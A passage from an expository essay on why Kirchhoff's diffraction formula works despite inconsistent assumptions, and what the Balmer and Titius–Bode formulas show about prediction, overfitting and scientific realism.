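To apply the theorem, suppose that a source lights an opaque screen with an opening in it, and that P is on the dark side. The closed surface consists of the opening, the back of the screen, and a huge dome that encloses P from behind. The theorem needs the value and slope of U on all of these, but nobody knows them until the problem has been solved. Kirchhoff's approach was to assume them:

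- In the opening, U and its slope are what they would be if the screen were absent.
- On the back of the screen, U and its slope are both zero.
- The dome contributes nothing. Light reaching it is travelling outwards, so the two terms of the integral cancel more and more closely as the dome grows.
- The source and P are both many wavelengths from the opening.

The assumptions about the opening and the screen are a more exact version of Stokes's hypothesis that a screen merely stops part of the light. Putland (2022), in *Consistent derivation of Kirchhoff’s integral theorem and diffraction formula*, derives the same result by assuming instead that the screen removes the secondary sources it covers and leaves those in the opening unchanged.

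Only the opening is now left in the integral. At a distance r from a source of strength A, the light there is A e^(ikr)/r. Let α be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the opening, and β the angle between that perpendicular and the line to P. The slopes are

∂U/∂n = (ik − 1/r) cos α · U,

and

∂/∂n(e^(iks)/s) = −(ik − 1/s) cos β · e^(iks)/s.

The minus sign appears because moving into the region brings us closer to P. At many wavelengths' distance, 1/r and 1/s are tiny compared with k, so we can drop them. The integral theorem then gives

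U(P) = −(ik/4π) ∬ (cos α + cos β) · (A e^(ikr)/r) · (e^(iks)/s) dS.

Since k/4π is 1/(2λ), this is

U(P) = −(i/λ) ∬ ½(cos α + cos β) · (A e^(ikr)/r) · (e^(iks)/s) dS.

To compare this with Fresnel's sum, replace the flat surface across the opening with the part of a spherical wavefront that fills it, at distance a from the source. Every incoming ray now meets the surface head-on, so cos α is 1 and β is the angle χ from straight ahead:

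U(P) = −(i/λ) ∬ ½(1 + cos χ) · (A e^(ika)/a) · (e^(iks)/s) dS.

This is the integral from Fresnel's theory with both factors filled in: C is −i/λ and K(χ) is (1 + cos χ)/2.

The quarter-cycle shift comes from the slopes. A wave is steepest where it passes through zero and level at its crests, so its slope is a quarter of a cycle out of step with its height. The i in ik represents this shift. The 1/λ comes from k, because a shorter wave of the same height is steeper. In the obliquity factor, the 1 comes from the slope of the arriving light and the cos χ from its value. The same split appears in Stokes's calculation, where the 1 comes from the velocity, which is proportional to the slope in a travelling wave, and the cosine comes from the displacement.

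The zone argument already gave the shift and the 1/λ without the wave equation. Putland (2019), in *A tautological theory of diffraction*, derives them from an identity that holds for any smooth function of time, ψ(t). Let τ be the extra delay along an indirect path, and let g(τ) be any smooth weight that falls from 1 at zero delay to 0 at the longest delay, T. Integration by parts gives

ψ(t) = ∫ [g(τ) ψ′(t − τ) − g′(τ) ψ(t − τ)] dτ, for τ from 0 to T.

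For light of a single frequency, ψ′ is −iω times ψ. The −i gives the quarter-cycle shift, and ω, which is 2πc/λ, gives the 1/λ. At high frequencies the ψ′ term dominates the other one. The identity holds for every permitted g, and would also hold if ψ described the diffusion of heat, so we need the wave equation to determine the obliquity factor.

### Obliquity factors at wide angles

The table compares Kirchhoff's factor with cos χ, which comes from a theory that specifies only the value of the light in the plane of the screen, and with 1, which comes from a theory that specifies only its slope there.

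| Angle χ | (1 + cos χ)/2 | cos χ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.992 | 0.985 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.933 | 0.866 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |

At 10° the largest difference is only 1.5%. At 60° the intensities, which are the squares of these amplitudes, are 0.56, 0.25 and 1.

Kirchhoff's factor also differs from the one that textbooks usually attribute to Fresnel, which falls to zero at 90°. In Kirchhoff's formula, a patch of wavefront sends light directly sideways with half its forward amplitude, and the factor reaches zero only at 180°, so the derivation does not justify the textbook factor.

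Putland notes that Max Born and Emil Wolf's textbook *Principles of Optics* assumes the obliquity factor is zero at 90° when deriving −i/λ for unobstructed light. Putland shows that, as in the zone argument, the factor only needs to fall smoothly to zero by the far side of the source, which Kirchhoff's factor does.

Besides giving values at wide angles, the derivation shows when some of its own approximations will fail. With the small terms restored, the bracket that multiplies each secondary wave from a spherical wavefront is

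−ik(1 + cos χ) + (cos χ)/s + 1/a.

In the forward direction, for red light of 638 nm with the source and P each a metre from the wavefront, the last two terms together are about a ten-millionth of the first. If both distances are ten wavelengths instead, they are 1.6% of it. As with the pendulum, anyone can calculate these ratios before doing an experiment.

The algebra contains no term, however, for the error in the values assumed at the screen. Physicists generally expect the formula to be accurate when the opening is much wider than a wavelength and P is many wavelengths away from it. Within a few wavelengths of an edge, the screen changes the light in the opening. Klaus Mielenz notes that Kirchhoff's integral can still be applied close to the opening, but that it gives the wrong flow of energy across the opening's plane. Stokes's comparisons of paper with foil, and of hair with wire,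 had supported the hypothesis about screens only near the forward direction. Kirchhoff's stricter version of the hypothesis requires values and slopes that no real wave can have together.

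## Where Kirchhoff's formula works although its assumptions are false

Poincaré pointed out the contradiction in 1892. If we move the observation point P right up to the screen, Kirchhoff's formula does not give back the values that he assumed there. A round hole shows this most simply. Suppose a flat wave of amplitude 1 meets a hole of radius w head-on. Mielenz (2009), in *Issues in Optical Diffraction Theory*, works out Kirchhoff's integral at a distance z behind the centre of the hole:

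U = e^(ikz) − ½(1 + z/W) e^(ikW),

where W = √(w² + z²) is the distance from P to the rim. In the hole itself z is zero, and the formula gives 1 − ½e^(ikw). Kirchhoff had assumed 1. If the radius is exactly five wavelengths, e^(ikw) is 1 and the amplitude comes out as ½, so the intensity is a quarter of what he put in. At five and a half wavelengths it is 2¼ times what he put in.

Kirchhoff specified both the value and the slope of the light wave over the whole plane of the screen. Either one is enough to determine the wave beyond the screen, so anyone who chooses both is likely to choose an inconsistent pair.

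Kirchhoff's assumption that U and its slope are both zero on the back of the screen is particularly bad. If U is zero all over a patch of the screen, its second derivatives along the screen are zero too, and by the wave equation so is its second derivative away from the screen. Since the slope is also zero, the same reasoning makes every higher derivative zero, so U must be zero everywhere behind the screen. Kirchhoff's assumptions therefore imply that no light gets past the screen, even though his diffraction formula, derived from the same assumptions, predicts that some does.

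### Consistent versions of the theory

The physicists Lord Rayleigh and, later, Arnold Sommerfeld avoided the contradiction by using only one of the two conditions. In Green's theorem, Kirchhoff had used a spherical wave centred on P. If we subtract an identical wave centred on P's mirror image, on the other side of the screen, the two waves cancel everywhere on the screen's plane, so the term containing the slope of the light disappears from the integral. If we add the mirror wave instead, the term containing the value of the light disappears.

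This gives two theories. The first Rayleigh–Sommerfeld theory assumes that the value of the light is that of the undisturbed wave in the opening and zero behind the screen. The second makes the same assumption about the slope. Their obliquity factors are cos χ and 1, and Kirchhoff's is (1 + cos χ)/2, as listed in the earlier table. Kowarz's *Diffraction Effects in the Near Field* shows that for a flat screen Kirchhoff's field is exactly the average of the other two. The three integrals give different answers because we put in guesses for the value and slope. If we put in the true value and slope over the whole plane, all three would give the same, correct answer.

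The table gives the intensity behind the centre of a hole with a radius of five wavelengths, as a multiple of the incoming intensity.

| Distance from hole | Value specified | Kirchhoff | Slope specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 wavelength | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 5 wavelengths | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 20 wavelengths | 3.39 | 3.44 | 3.50 |
| 50 wavelengths | 1.982 | 1.987 | 1.992 |

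The theories disagree completely in the hole, but by only 0.5% fifty wavelengths away, which for red light is a thirtieth of a millimetre. *"Quantum Interference with Slits" Revisited* (2010) reports that four approximate methods for slits, including these three, similarly agree for short wavelengths and small angles when the light arrives head-on, but differ at long wavelengths and large angles.

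The two consistent theories are not necessarily truer than Kirchhoff's. *A Tutorial on the Classical Theories of Electromagnetic Scattering and Diffraction* (2020) calls a single condition "much more mathematically palatable", but still an approximation. *Line-Integral Representations of the Diffraction of Scalar Fields* (2011) objects that assuming an undisturbed wave in the opening still ignores the screen's effect on the light there.

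Kirchhoff's theory can even be more accurate than its alternatives. The philosophers Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, cite work by the physicist Michael Totzeck for the claim that it is more accurate than both alternatives in many circumstances, although each alternative does best in some range. However, Totzeck (1990), in *Validity of the scalar Kirchhoff and Rayleigh-Sommerfeld diffraction theories in the near-field*, studied only small transparent objects that slightly delay the light passing through them, at distances of less than a few wavelengths, rather than an opaque screen with a slit in it.

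Which version of Kirchhoff's approximation works best also depends on the screen. *Beugung von Schallwellen an der kreisförmigen Öffnung im schallharten Schirm* (1952) describes measurements of sound behind round holes in a rigid screen, with radii from half a wavelength to four wavelengths. Of two approximate solutions based on Kirchhoff's theory, the one that uses the value of the wave in the hole fitted the measurements fairly well even for the smallest hole. With a thin rigid screen, the wave in the hole has exactly the value it would have if the screen were absent.

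### The same formula from different assumptions

In 1966 E. W. Marchand and Emil Wolf derived Kirchhoff's formula exactly from consistent assumptions. They assumed that light scatters off the edges of the opening, so that the field in the opening is the undisturbed wave plus a wave from the rim. The formula for the round hole has this form. Its first term, e^(ikz), is the undisturbed wave, and its second is a wave that has travelled the distance W from the rim. At the centre of a hole with a radius of five wavelengths, the wave from the rim halves the amplitude, which agrees with Marchand and Wolf's assumption but contradicts Kirchhoff's assumption that the field in the opening is undisturbed.

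Consistency alone is easy to obtain this way. Kirchhoff's integral satisfies the wave equation behind the screen, so it has some value and slope at the screen, and starting from those gives the same integral back. Marchand and Wolf went further by giving a physical reason for these values. According to Saatsi and Vickers, these values are also close to what Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, give for light in an opening. The intensity has several peaks and troughs across the opening, whereas Kirchhoff had assumed it was constant.

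Friedrich Kottler had already found another consistent interpretation, in which Kirchhoff's values and slopes are the amounts by which the light's values and slopes jump across a surface covered in secondary sources. Putland uses the same jumps in his derivation. So the same formula can follow from several incompatible descriptions of the light in the opening, and measurements far behind the screen cannot distinguish between them.

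### Why the error does little harm

Maxwell's equations allow a direct check of Kirchhoff's assumptions. The usual test case is a long slit in an infinitely thin, perfectly conducting screen. The result depends on the polarization of the light.

For this ideal screen, two of Kirchhoff's four conditions hold exactly in each polarization. If the electric field lies along the slit, it vanishes on the metal, as he assumed. Its slope in the slit is also the undisturbed slope, because the currents in a flat screen radiate equally to both sides and so add nothing to the slope there. But its value in the slit and its slope behind the screen differ from what he assumed. If the magnetic field lies along the slit, its value in the slit and its slope behind the screen are the ones he assumed, and the other two conditions fail.

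Kowarz computed the fields for slits from 0.2 to 5 wavelengths wide, with less than 4% error in the amplitude. When the electric field lay along the slit, it dropped to zero at the edges and had one or more peaks between them, with more in wider slits. In the other polarization, the magnetic field was nearly constant across the slit. Yet a few wavelengths beyond the slit, the two fields looked much alike.

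The physicist Geoffrey Brooker explains why in his textbook *Modern Classical Optics*, which Saatsi and Vickers draw on. The difference between the true electric field and Kirchhoff's flat one is close to a sine wave across the slit, with a period of one wavelength. To see what such a ripple does, we can use the rule for the light that a slit sends to a distant point at an angle θ from straight ahead. Apart from the obliquity factor, its amplitude is proportional to

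∫ U(x) e^(−ikx sin θ) dx,

where x is the distance across the slit. A ripple that repeats every p adds up strongly only where sin θ = ±λ/p. If p is 20 wavelengths, the light goes off at about 3° on each side. If p is one wavelength, sin θ is 1, and the light goes off at 90°, along the screen. A finer ripple has no direction in which to travel, and it dies away within about a wavelength. Kowarz gives essentially the same explanation for why the two polarizations become alike.

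The slit has a limited width, so a little of the ripple does leak into other directions. Suppose the error were cos(2πx/λ), a ripple as tall as the flat field itself. In a slit of width a, it would change the amplitude straight ahead by a fraction

sin(πa/λ) / (πa/λ),

which is never more than λ/(πa). For Fresnel's 2 mm slit and red light, that is one part in 10,000. For a slit about five wavelengths wide it is at most about 6%, and for one half a wavelength wide it is 64%. The slit has to hold many ripples before they can cancel.

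The ripple is also much smaller in a wide slit. In 1896 Sommerfeld published an exact solution for light passing a single straight edge, which Mielenz reproduces. For an electric field along the edge, the solution makes the size of the departure from the undisturbed wave, at a distance x into the opening, about

0.225 √(λ/x).

This is 23% one wavelength from the edge and 2% a hundred wavelengths from it. Adding the effects of two edges gives nearly 30% in the middle of a slit five wavelengths wide, but about 1% in the middle of Fresnel's. Kirchhoff's formula works for ordinary openings because his assumption is nearly true over most of a wide opening, and because the light due to the error goes almost entirely sideways.

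### Where the formula fails

These explanations also imply that the formula should be less accurate close to the screen, where the ripple has not yet died away. Mielenz compared Kirchhoff's integral for a straight edge with the forward-travelling part of Sommerfeld's exact solution. The intensities were similar at one wavelength from the screen and differed by less than 0.01 of the incoming intensity at ten wavelengths. In the plane of the opening, the formula can be wrong by a factor of four, as in the earlier example of the round hole.

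Polarization matters at large angles. According to University of Helsinki lecture notes on a version of Kirchhoff's method for electromagnetic fields, polarization effects are unimportant when light meets a hole head-on and the hole is much larger than a wavelength, but large deviations can occur in oblique directions. Kirchhoff's original formula describes the vibration at each point with a single number, so it cannot represent these effects.

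Kirchhoff's formula is least accurate for very small holes. In 1944 the physicist Hans Bethe published a solution of Maxwell's equations for a round hole much smaller than a wavelength in a perfectly conducting screen. Kirchhoff's method assumes that the incoming wave fills such a hole undisturbed, but the metal suppresses the electric field parallel to its surface, and the hole is too narrow for the field to recover. Bethe found that the hole radiates like a tiny magnet lying in the plane of the screen together with a tiny pair of opposite electric charges aligned at right angles to the screen. The fields are weaker than Kirchhoff's method predicts by a factor of the order of the hole's radius divided by the wavelength.

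This changes how quickly the light fades as the hole shrinks. Kirchhoff's amplitude is proportional to the area of the hole, so a hole with a tenth of the radius lets through a ten-thousandth of the light. Bethe's amplitude contains one more power of the radius, so the same reduction lets through a millionth. Multiplying Kirchhoff's formula by a constant could not correct this, because the formula's dependence on the radius is wrong.

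Engineers do work in this regime. Kowarz describes microscopes that scan an opening smaller than a wavelength across a specimen, less than a wavelength away from it, to see details that an ordinary microscope would blur. Neither condition for the success of Kirchhoff's formula holds in these microscopes.

### What successful predictions say about their premises

Scientific realists hold that most successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Their best-known argument is that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Saatsi and Vickers use Kirchhoff's formula to argue against a strong version of this view, which they call naive optimism. It holds that whenever a theory has significant success in predicting something new, it succeeds because the assumptions essential to deriving the prediction are true.

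Realists usually deal with false theories by separating the parts needed for their successful results from the parts that were not. Fresnel believed in an elastic ether, for example, but his results did not depend on it, and the equations he needed survive in the modern theory. Saatsi and Vickers argue that this defence is not available for Kirchhoff, because he needed his conditions at the screen to get from the integral theorem to the diffraction formula. He had a plausible physical reason for those conditions and did not find them by trial and error, yet they were badly wrong about the light in the opening.

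The case is strongest for slits a few wavelengths wide, where the error in the assumed field is large but the predicted distant pattern is still accurate. Saatsi and Vickers go too far in saying that the assumption about the opening is not even approximately true, since for an opening like Fresnel's it is wrong by only a few per cent over most of the width. A realist could also say that Kirchhoff was right about the field's slow variation across the opening, which is the part that matters, and wrong only about the fine ripple. This fairly describes why the formula works. But Kirchhoff assumed more than that, and nobody could have identified the harmless part of his assumption from the agreement with experiment alone.

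Philosophers dispute how much one such case proves. James Ladyman argued that even one or two would be enough to undermine the realist's argument, because whatever explains the success of those theories without appealing to their truth might also explain the success of all other successful theories. Saatsi and Vickers disagree, suggesting that diffraction is peculiar because many different fields in an opening lead to almost the same pattern. Physicists discovered this by studying waves, and it is no reason to expect the same of the evidence for atoms or genes. Brooker remarks that "Nature has been unusually kind to us" in this case. Saatsi and Vickers admit that it is hard to say in general which areas of science are like diffraction, and warn that philosophers have examined only a handful of historical cases closely.

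A calculation that Sommerfeld made in 1916 suggests that diffraction is not alone. Many of the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen are really groups of lines very close together, called the fine structure. Sommerfeld pictured the electron as a tiny planet on an elliptical orbit, moving fast enough for relativity to matter, and allowed only certain orbits. This gave the energies

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n − k + √(k² − α²))²),

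where m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, n and k are whole numbers with k between 1 and n, and α is a constant close to 1/137. In 1928 the English physicist Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory of the electron gave exactly the same formula. Yet in that theory the electron does not follow an orbit, and it has a property called spin that Sommerfeld knew nothing about.

Sommerfeld's two omissions offset each other, so correcting only the first makes his prediction worse. If we treat the electron as a wave but still leave out spin, k becomes a whole number plus a half, and the predicted gap between the levels with n = 2 is 2.7 times too large. Including spin shifts k by another half, which makes it a whole number again.

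Kirchhoff's formula works because many different fields can produce the same diffraction pattern, so the error in his assumptions hardly affects the predictions for distant measurements. This cannot explain the success of Sommerfeld's hydrogen formula, because each of his errors strongly affects the predicted fine structure. A realist therefore needs a second explanation. In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers (2020) accepts that the central elements of Sommerfeld's theory were not even approximately true, but argues that enough of the relevant structure carries over into Dirac's theory to explain the agreement.

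These two cases show that a physical picture can be wrong in more than one way even when predictions derived from it are accurate, but they are too few to establish how common such successes are. Physicists learned that Sommerfeld's orbits were wrong partly by trying the same kind of calculation on other atoms. It failed for helium, which has just one more electron than hydrogen.

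## Two fitted formulas: Balmer's spectral lines and the Titius–Bode distances

In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the hydrogen lines whose fine structure Sommerfeld later calculated. He did so by looking for a pattern in the wavelengths of four of the lines. More than a century earlier, a similar search had produced the Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. Neither formula was derived from a theory, and both later matched observations that had not been used to fit their constants. Physicists still use Balmer's formula, but the Titius–Bode rule failed for Neptune.

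### Four lines and one constant

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at certain sharply defined wavelengths, called spectral lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them very accurately. As Balmer explains in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, the four wavelengths are close to 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 364.56 nm. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second and fourth fractions by 4 turns the series into 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32. The numerators are now the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator, so

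λ = B n²/(n² − 4), with B = 364.56 nm.

B is a fitted factor, calculated from Ångström's measurements. In the table, only the first four lines contributed to it.

| n | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.208 | 656.210 | Ångström |
| 4 | 486.080 | 486.074 | Ångström |
| 5 | 434.000 | 434.010 | Ångström |
| 6 | 410.130 | 410.120 | Ångström |
| 7 | 396.965 | 396.9 | Vogel |
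| 8 | 388.864 | 388.75 | Huggins |
| 9 | 383.498 | 383.4 | Huggins |
| 10 | 379.750 | 379.5 | Huggins |
| 11 | 377.024 | 376.75 | Huggins |

Balmer says that he knew of no fifth line when he calculated its wavelength, and wondered whether the formula might not apply generally. A professor, E. Hagenbach, then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had measured several more lines, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula matched these to within 0.07%, an error about thirty times larger than for Ångström's lines, and the measured values were all lower than the formula's. Balmer blamed the measurements, since different observers disagreed by 0.09% even about the red line. He was right. Modern measurements put the line for n = 8 at 388.905 nm, closer to his figure than to Huggins's.

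### Two ways to extend the formula

Balmer suspected that the 4 in his formula was the square of 2, and that other whole numbers might give other series of lines. He proposed

λ = B n₂²/(n₂² − n₁²),

with the same B for every n₁. His own lines have n₁ = 2. Setting n₁ to 1 gives nothing new, because every line in that series is already in the first one. Nobody had seen any lines with n₁ = 3, and he supposed that they would need quite different temperatures and pressures.

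In 1890, according to ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula*, the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg generalized the formula in a different way, using the reciprocal of the wavelength:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²).

When n₁ is 2, this is Balmer's formula with R = 4/B. For other values of n₁ the two versions give different wavelengths, because Rydberg's multiplies Balmer's fraction by n₁²/R and Balmer's multiplies it by the constant B. For the first line with n₁ = 3, Balmer's version predicts 833 nm and Rydberg's about 1,875 nm. Every line in the table fits both versions equally well, so only measurements of a new series could show which is right.

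Friedrich Paschen found the line near 1,875 nm in 1908. By then Theodore Lyman had begun to find the series with n₁ = 1, far in the ultraviolet, where Balmer's version has no lines. The magazine Spectroscopy dates the discovery of the series with n₁ = 4, 5 and 6 to 1922, 1924 and 1953. Balmer's own extension failed at the first new series, but Rydberg's formula holds from about 0.12 to over 12 micrometres, although Balmer had started with four lines between 0.41 and 0.66 micrometres.

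### What Bohr's derivation added

In 1913 Niels Bohr, in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, adopted Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, in which electrons surround a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus. The older physics did not determine how large such an atom should be. Bohr observed that Planck's constant h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, can be combined with the electron's mass m and charge e to give a length about the size of an atom. In modern units, this is ε₀h²/(πme²), or 0.053 nm, where ε₀ is the constant that sets the strength of electric forces.

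The simplest version of the derivation has one electron circling a nucleus of charge Ze at speed v and distance r. The electric attraction keeps it in its orbit, so

Ze²/(4πε₀r²) = mv²/r.

Bohr allowed only orbits in which mvr is a whole number n times h/2π. Eliminating v and r gives the energy of each orbit:

E = −Z²me⁴/(8ε₀²h²n²).

When the electron drops from orbit n₂ to orbit n₁, the atom sends out the difference as light of energy hc/λ, where c is the speed of light. Therefore

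1/λ = Z² · me⁴/(8ε₀²h³c) · (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²).

For hydrogen, Z is 1, and this is Rydberg's formula with R = me⁴/(8ε₀²h³c). Bohr knew Balmer's formula when he chose the rule for the orbits, so he had fitted the rule to the formula's form, but he did not adjust the value of R to the spectrum. He fixed the h/2π by requiring that, for very large orbits, the light's frequency should equal the electron's orbital frequency, as classical physics predicts. With the values of m, e and h available in 1913, he calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for R times c, against 3.29 × 10¹⁵ from the spectrum. The 6% gap was within the uncertainty in m, e and h.

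The derivation also shows how R should change for a different atom. Helium has a nuclear charge of 2, and ionized helium has lost one of its two electrons, so Z² multiplies R by 4. With n₁ = 4 the formula becomes

1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/n²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²),

which looks like Balmer's series with half-integers allowed. Astronomers had seen such lines in a star in 1896 and attributed them to hydrogen. The English spectroscopist Alfred Fowler later produced them in a tube containing both gases. Bohr attributed them to helium, and Fowler objected that his measurements did not fit a factor of exactly 4.

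Bohr replied that the nucleus moves too. It and the electron circle their common centre of gravity, which has the same effect as replacing m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294 times, so the ratio should be

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163.

Fowler's measurements gave 4.0016. The correction shifts the helium line nearest to hydrogen's red line by 0.27 nm, which spectroscopists could easily measure. Without the derivation, they would have had to fit a new constant for helium, just as the student with the pendulum would have needed a new c on the Moon.

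Later quantum theory dropped Bohr's and Sommerfeld's orbits but gives the same R. Balmer had noted that hydrogen has a second spectrum, with many lines that do not follow his formula at all. Bohr's derivation helps explain this failure, because it assumes one nucleus and one electron, while these lines come from hydrogen molecules, which have two of each.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius, a German professor, published his rule for the planets' distances in 1766, and the astronomer Johann Bode made it well known after repeating it in 1772. Taking the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1, the rule is

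d = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ.

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus (1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune (1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

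The rule fits the six planets known to Titius only with a special case and a gap. Mercury should have n = −1, which would put it at 0.55, but the rule drops the second term for Mercury. No known planet matched n = 3. Even the 0.4 may have had little to do with Mercury. Titius divided Saturn's distance into 100 parts, and the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt suggested in *Cosmos* that Titius might have chosen 4 parts for Mercury because 4 and 96 make 100.

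It is not hard to match six numbers with some series, as the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, remarks. Few people took much notice of the formula until William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Bode then urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap, and Ceres was found there in 1801. *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet* (1972) counts the discovery of Saturn's moon Hyperion in 1848 as a third success, since astronomers had already recognized a similar rule for Saturn's moons.

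The match for Ceres is less impressive than it looks, because Ceres is only the largest of many bodies spread over a wide belt. Vesta, another large one, orbits at 2.36. The formula failed for Neptune. A defender could assign the 38.8 to Pluto, which was discovered in 1930 and is at about 39.5, and leave Neptune out of the series. But then the next term should have a planet too, and York University's *Bode's (Titius') Law (1772)* gives that term as 77.2 and lists no known object there. No accepted theory gives the 0.4, the 0.3 or the doubling.

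### Whether predictions count for more

Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and the economist John Maynard Keynes later argued that it makes no difference whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. He thought predictions seem to be stronger evidence because someone who makes one usually has another reason to believe the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute through to recent attempts to explain what a successful prediction indicates.

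Balmer's paper shows why it is awkward to judge evidence by whether it came before or after the theory. In his opening sentence, Balmer says he used the ultraviolet measurements of Vogel and Huggins to look for a formula. Later he says he learned of those lines only after calculating the fifth. If evidence counts for more when a theorist hasn't used it, the value of five spectral lines as evidence depends on which statement is accurate. Worrall avoids this problem by asking whether the evidence was needed to construct the theory, and he applies the same test to the bright spot behind Fresnel's disc. Ångström's four lines are enough to determine both B and the pattern of squares, so the other five test the formula whatever Balmer knew.

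The four original lines were also good evidence for Balmer's formula. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Only about 140 fractions between 1 and 2 have denominators of 21 or less, so a random number in that range has about a 1% chance of being within one part in 40,000 of any of them. Fitting B uses one line, which leaves three to test the formula this way. The Titius–Bode rule faced an easier test with Uranus. Its terms nearly double beyond Saturn, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale has about a 6% chance of being within 2% of one of them. The lines Balmer used to build his formula therefore supported it more strongly than the successful prediction of Uranus's distance supported the Titius–Bode rule.

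### Overfitting

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a reason to distrust a very close fit. Measurements contain errors, and a formula with enough adjustable constants will fit those errors along with the underlying pattern, which is called overfitting. New measurements will have different errors, so fitting the old ones makes predictions worse.

A result that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 estimates how much of a fit is spurious. The Akaike criterion scores a formula by

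log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k,

where Pr is the probability of the data if that version is true, and k is the number of adjustable constants. A higher score means better expected predictions.

To see where the k comes from, suppose we measure one quantity N times, with errors of typical size σ, and take the average. The squared differences between the measurements and their average add up to about (N − 1)σ², because the average makes this sum as small as possible. For N new measurements and the same old average, the sum is about (N + 1)σ². If the errors follow a bell curve, the log probability falls by the sum divided by 2σ². The average therefore gives the original data a log probability that is higher than that of new data by 2σ²/2σ², or 1. Under Akaike's conditions, each additional fitted constant adds another 1 to this difference.

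Balmer's formula does very well by this measure. It has only one constant, while a quadratic in n has three and still misses Ångström's lines by up to 13 nm. A cubic has four constants and passes through all four lines exactly, but it puts the fifth line at 324.5 nm instead of 396.9 nm. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, points out that Akaike's theorem does not cover a formula with as many constants as data points. He recommends cross-validation, which leaves out one measurement at a time, fits the formula to the rest and checks its prediction for the missing one. In this test, Balmer's formula misses by at most about 0.015 nm. The cubic makes no definite prediction, because infinitely many cubics pass through the three remaining points.

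The Akaike score for the Titius–Bode rule depends on what we count as error. Astronomers in 1772 knew the planets' relative distances to much better than 5%, so if we count only measurement error, the rule is wrong about Mars and Saturn. The score improves only if we treat the misses as accidents of how the planets formed. Balmer's formula needed no such allowance, because its misses were no larger than the likely measurement errors.

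A later version of the rule is a clearer case of overfitting. In 1913 the Oxford astronomer Mary Blagg replaced the doubling with a ratio of 1.7275 and added a wavy correction, which she drew as a curve through the known distances. Her version matched all eight planets to within 0.4%, including Neptune. But her figure was 6% too high for Pluto and 6% too low for Uranus's moon Miranda, discovered in 1948.

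### Why Uranus was a poor guide to Neptune

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this argument to defend prediction, but only under certain conditions. In their example, Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of a data set and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator proposes hers after seeing all of it. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, Penny's successful prediction gives us no further reason to prefer her theory. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, while Annie's good fit might be due to overfitting.

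Balmer's formula has one constant and anyone can inspect it, so a scientist who had seen all nine lines before writing it down would deserve as much confidence as Balmer did. Blagg, like Annie, fitted a formula to data she already had, but she took too few precautions against overfitting. Bode's case is more troublesome because, like Penny, he stated his rule before the data that tested it were known. Uranus and Ceres fitted the rule about as well as the six older planets did, which was fair evidence that it was not overfitted to those six, but it failed for Neptune, the next planet discovered.

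Cross-validation would not have given a warning either. Fitted to the other five original planets, the rule puts Saturn at about 10, which is close enough by the rule's loose standard. Refitted with Ceres and Uranus, it still puts Neptune at about 38. The Akaike criterion and cross-validation estimate how well a formula will predict more data of the same kind. In Forster's explanation of the criterion, the imagined new observations of a planet come from the same stretch of its orbit as the old ones. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that when the inputs change, the best formula may change too. A straight line fitted to part of a curve may be the best possible line there, but a different part of the curve needs a different line. The original data may contain no sign of this, even if the fitting was faultless.

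Forster thinks that measures like these also leave out an important kind of evidence, the agreement of independent measurements. Under Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's distance divided by the square of its period is the same for every planet. Each planet provides its own measurement of that ratio, and the measurements agree. Values of R also agree, whether physicists obtain them from hydrogen, from ionized helium after correcting for the nucleus, or from m, e and h without a spectrum. The constants in the Titius–Bode rule have no such support. The large moons of Jupiter and Uranus are also regularly spaced, but not in the way one would expect from the rule.

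This agreement was good evidence that R would have the right value for other atoms with a single electron, but it could not show that Bohr's method would work for atoms with more than one. His theory gave the ratio for ionized helium correctly to four decimal places, but the same approach failed for ordinary helium.

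## Force laws read from a network trained on planetary orbits

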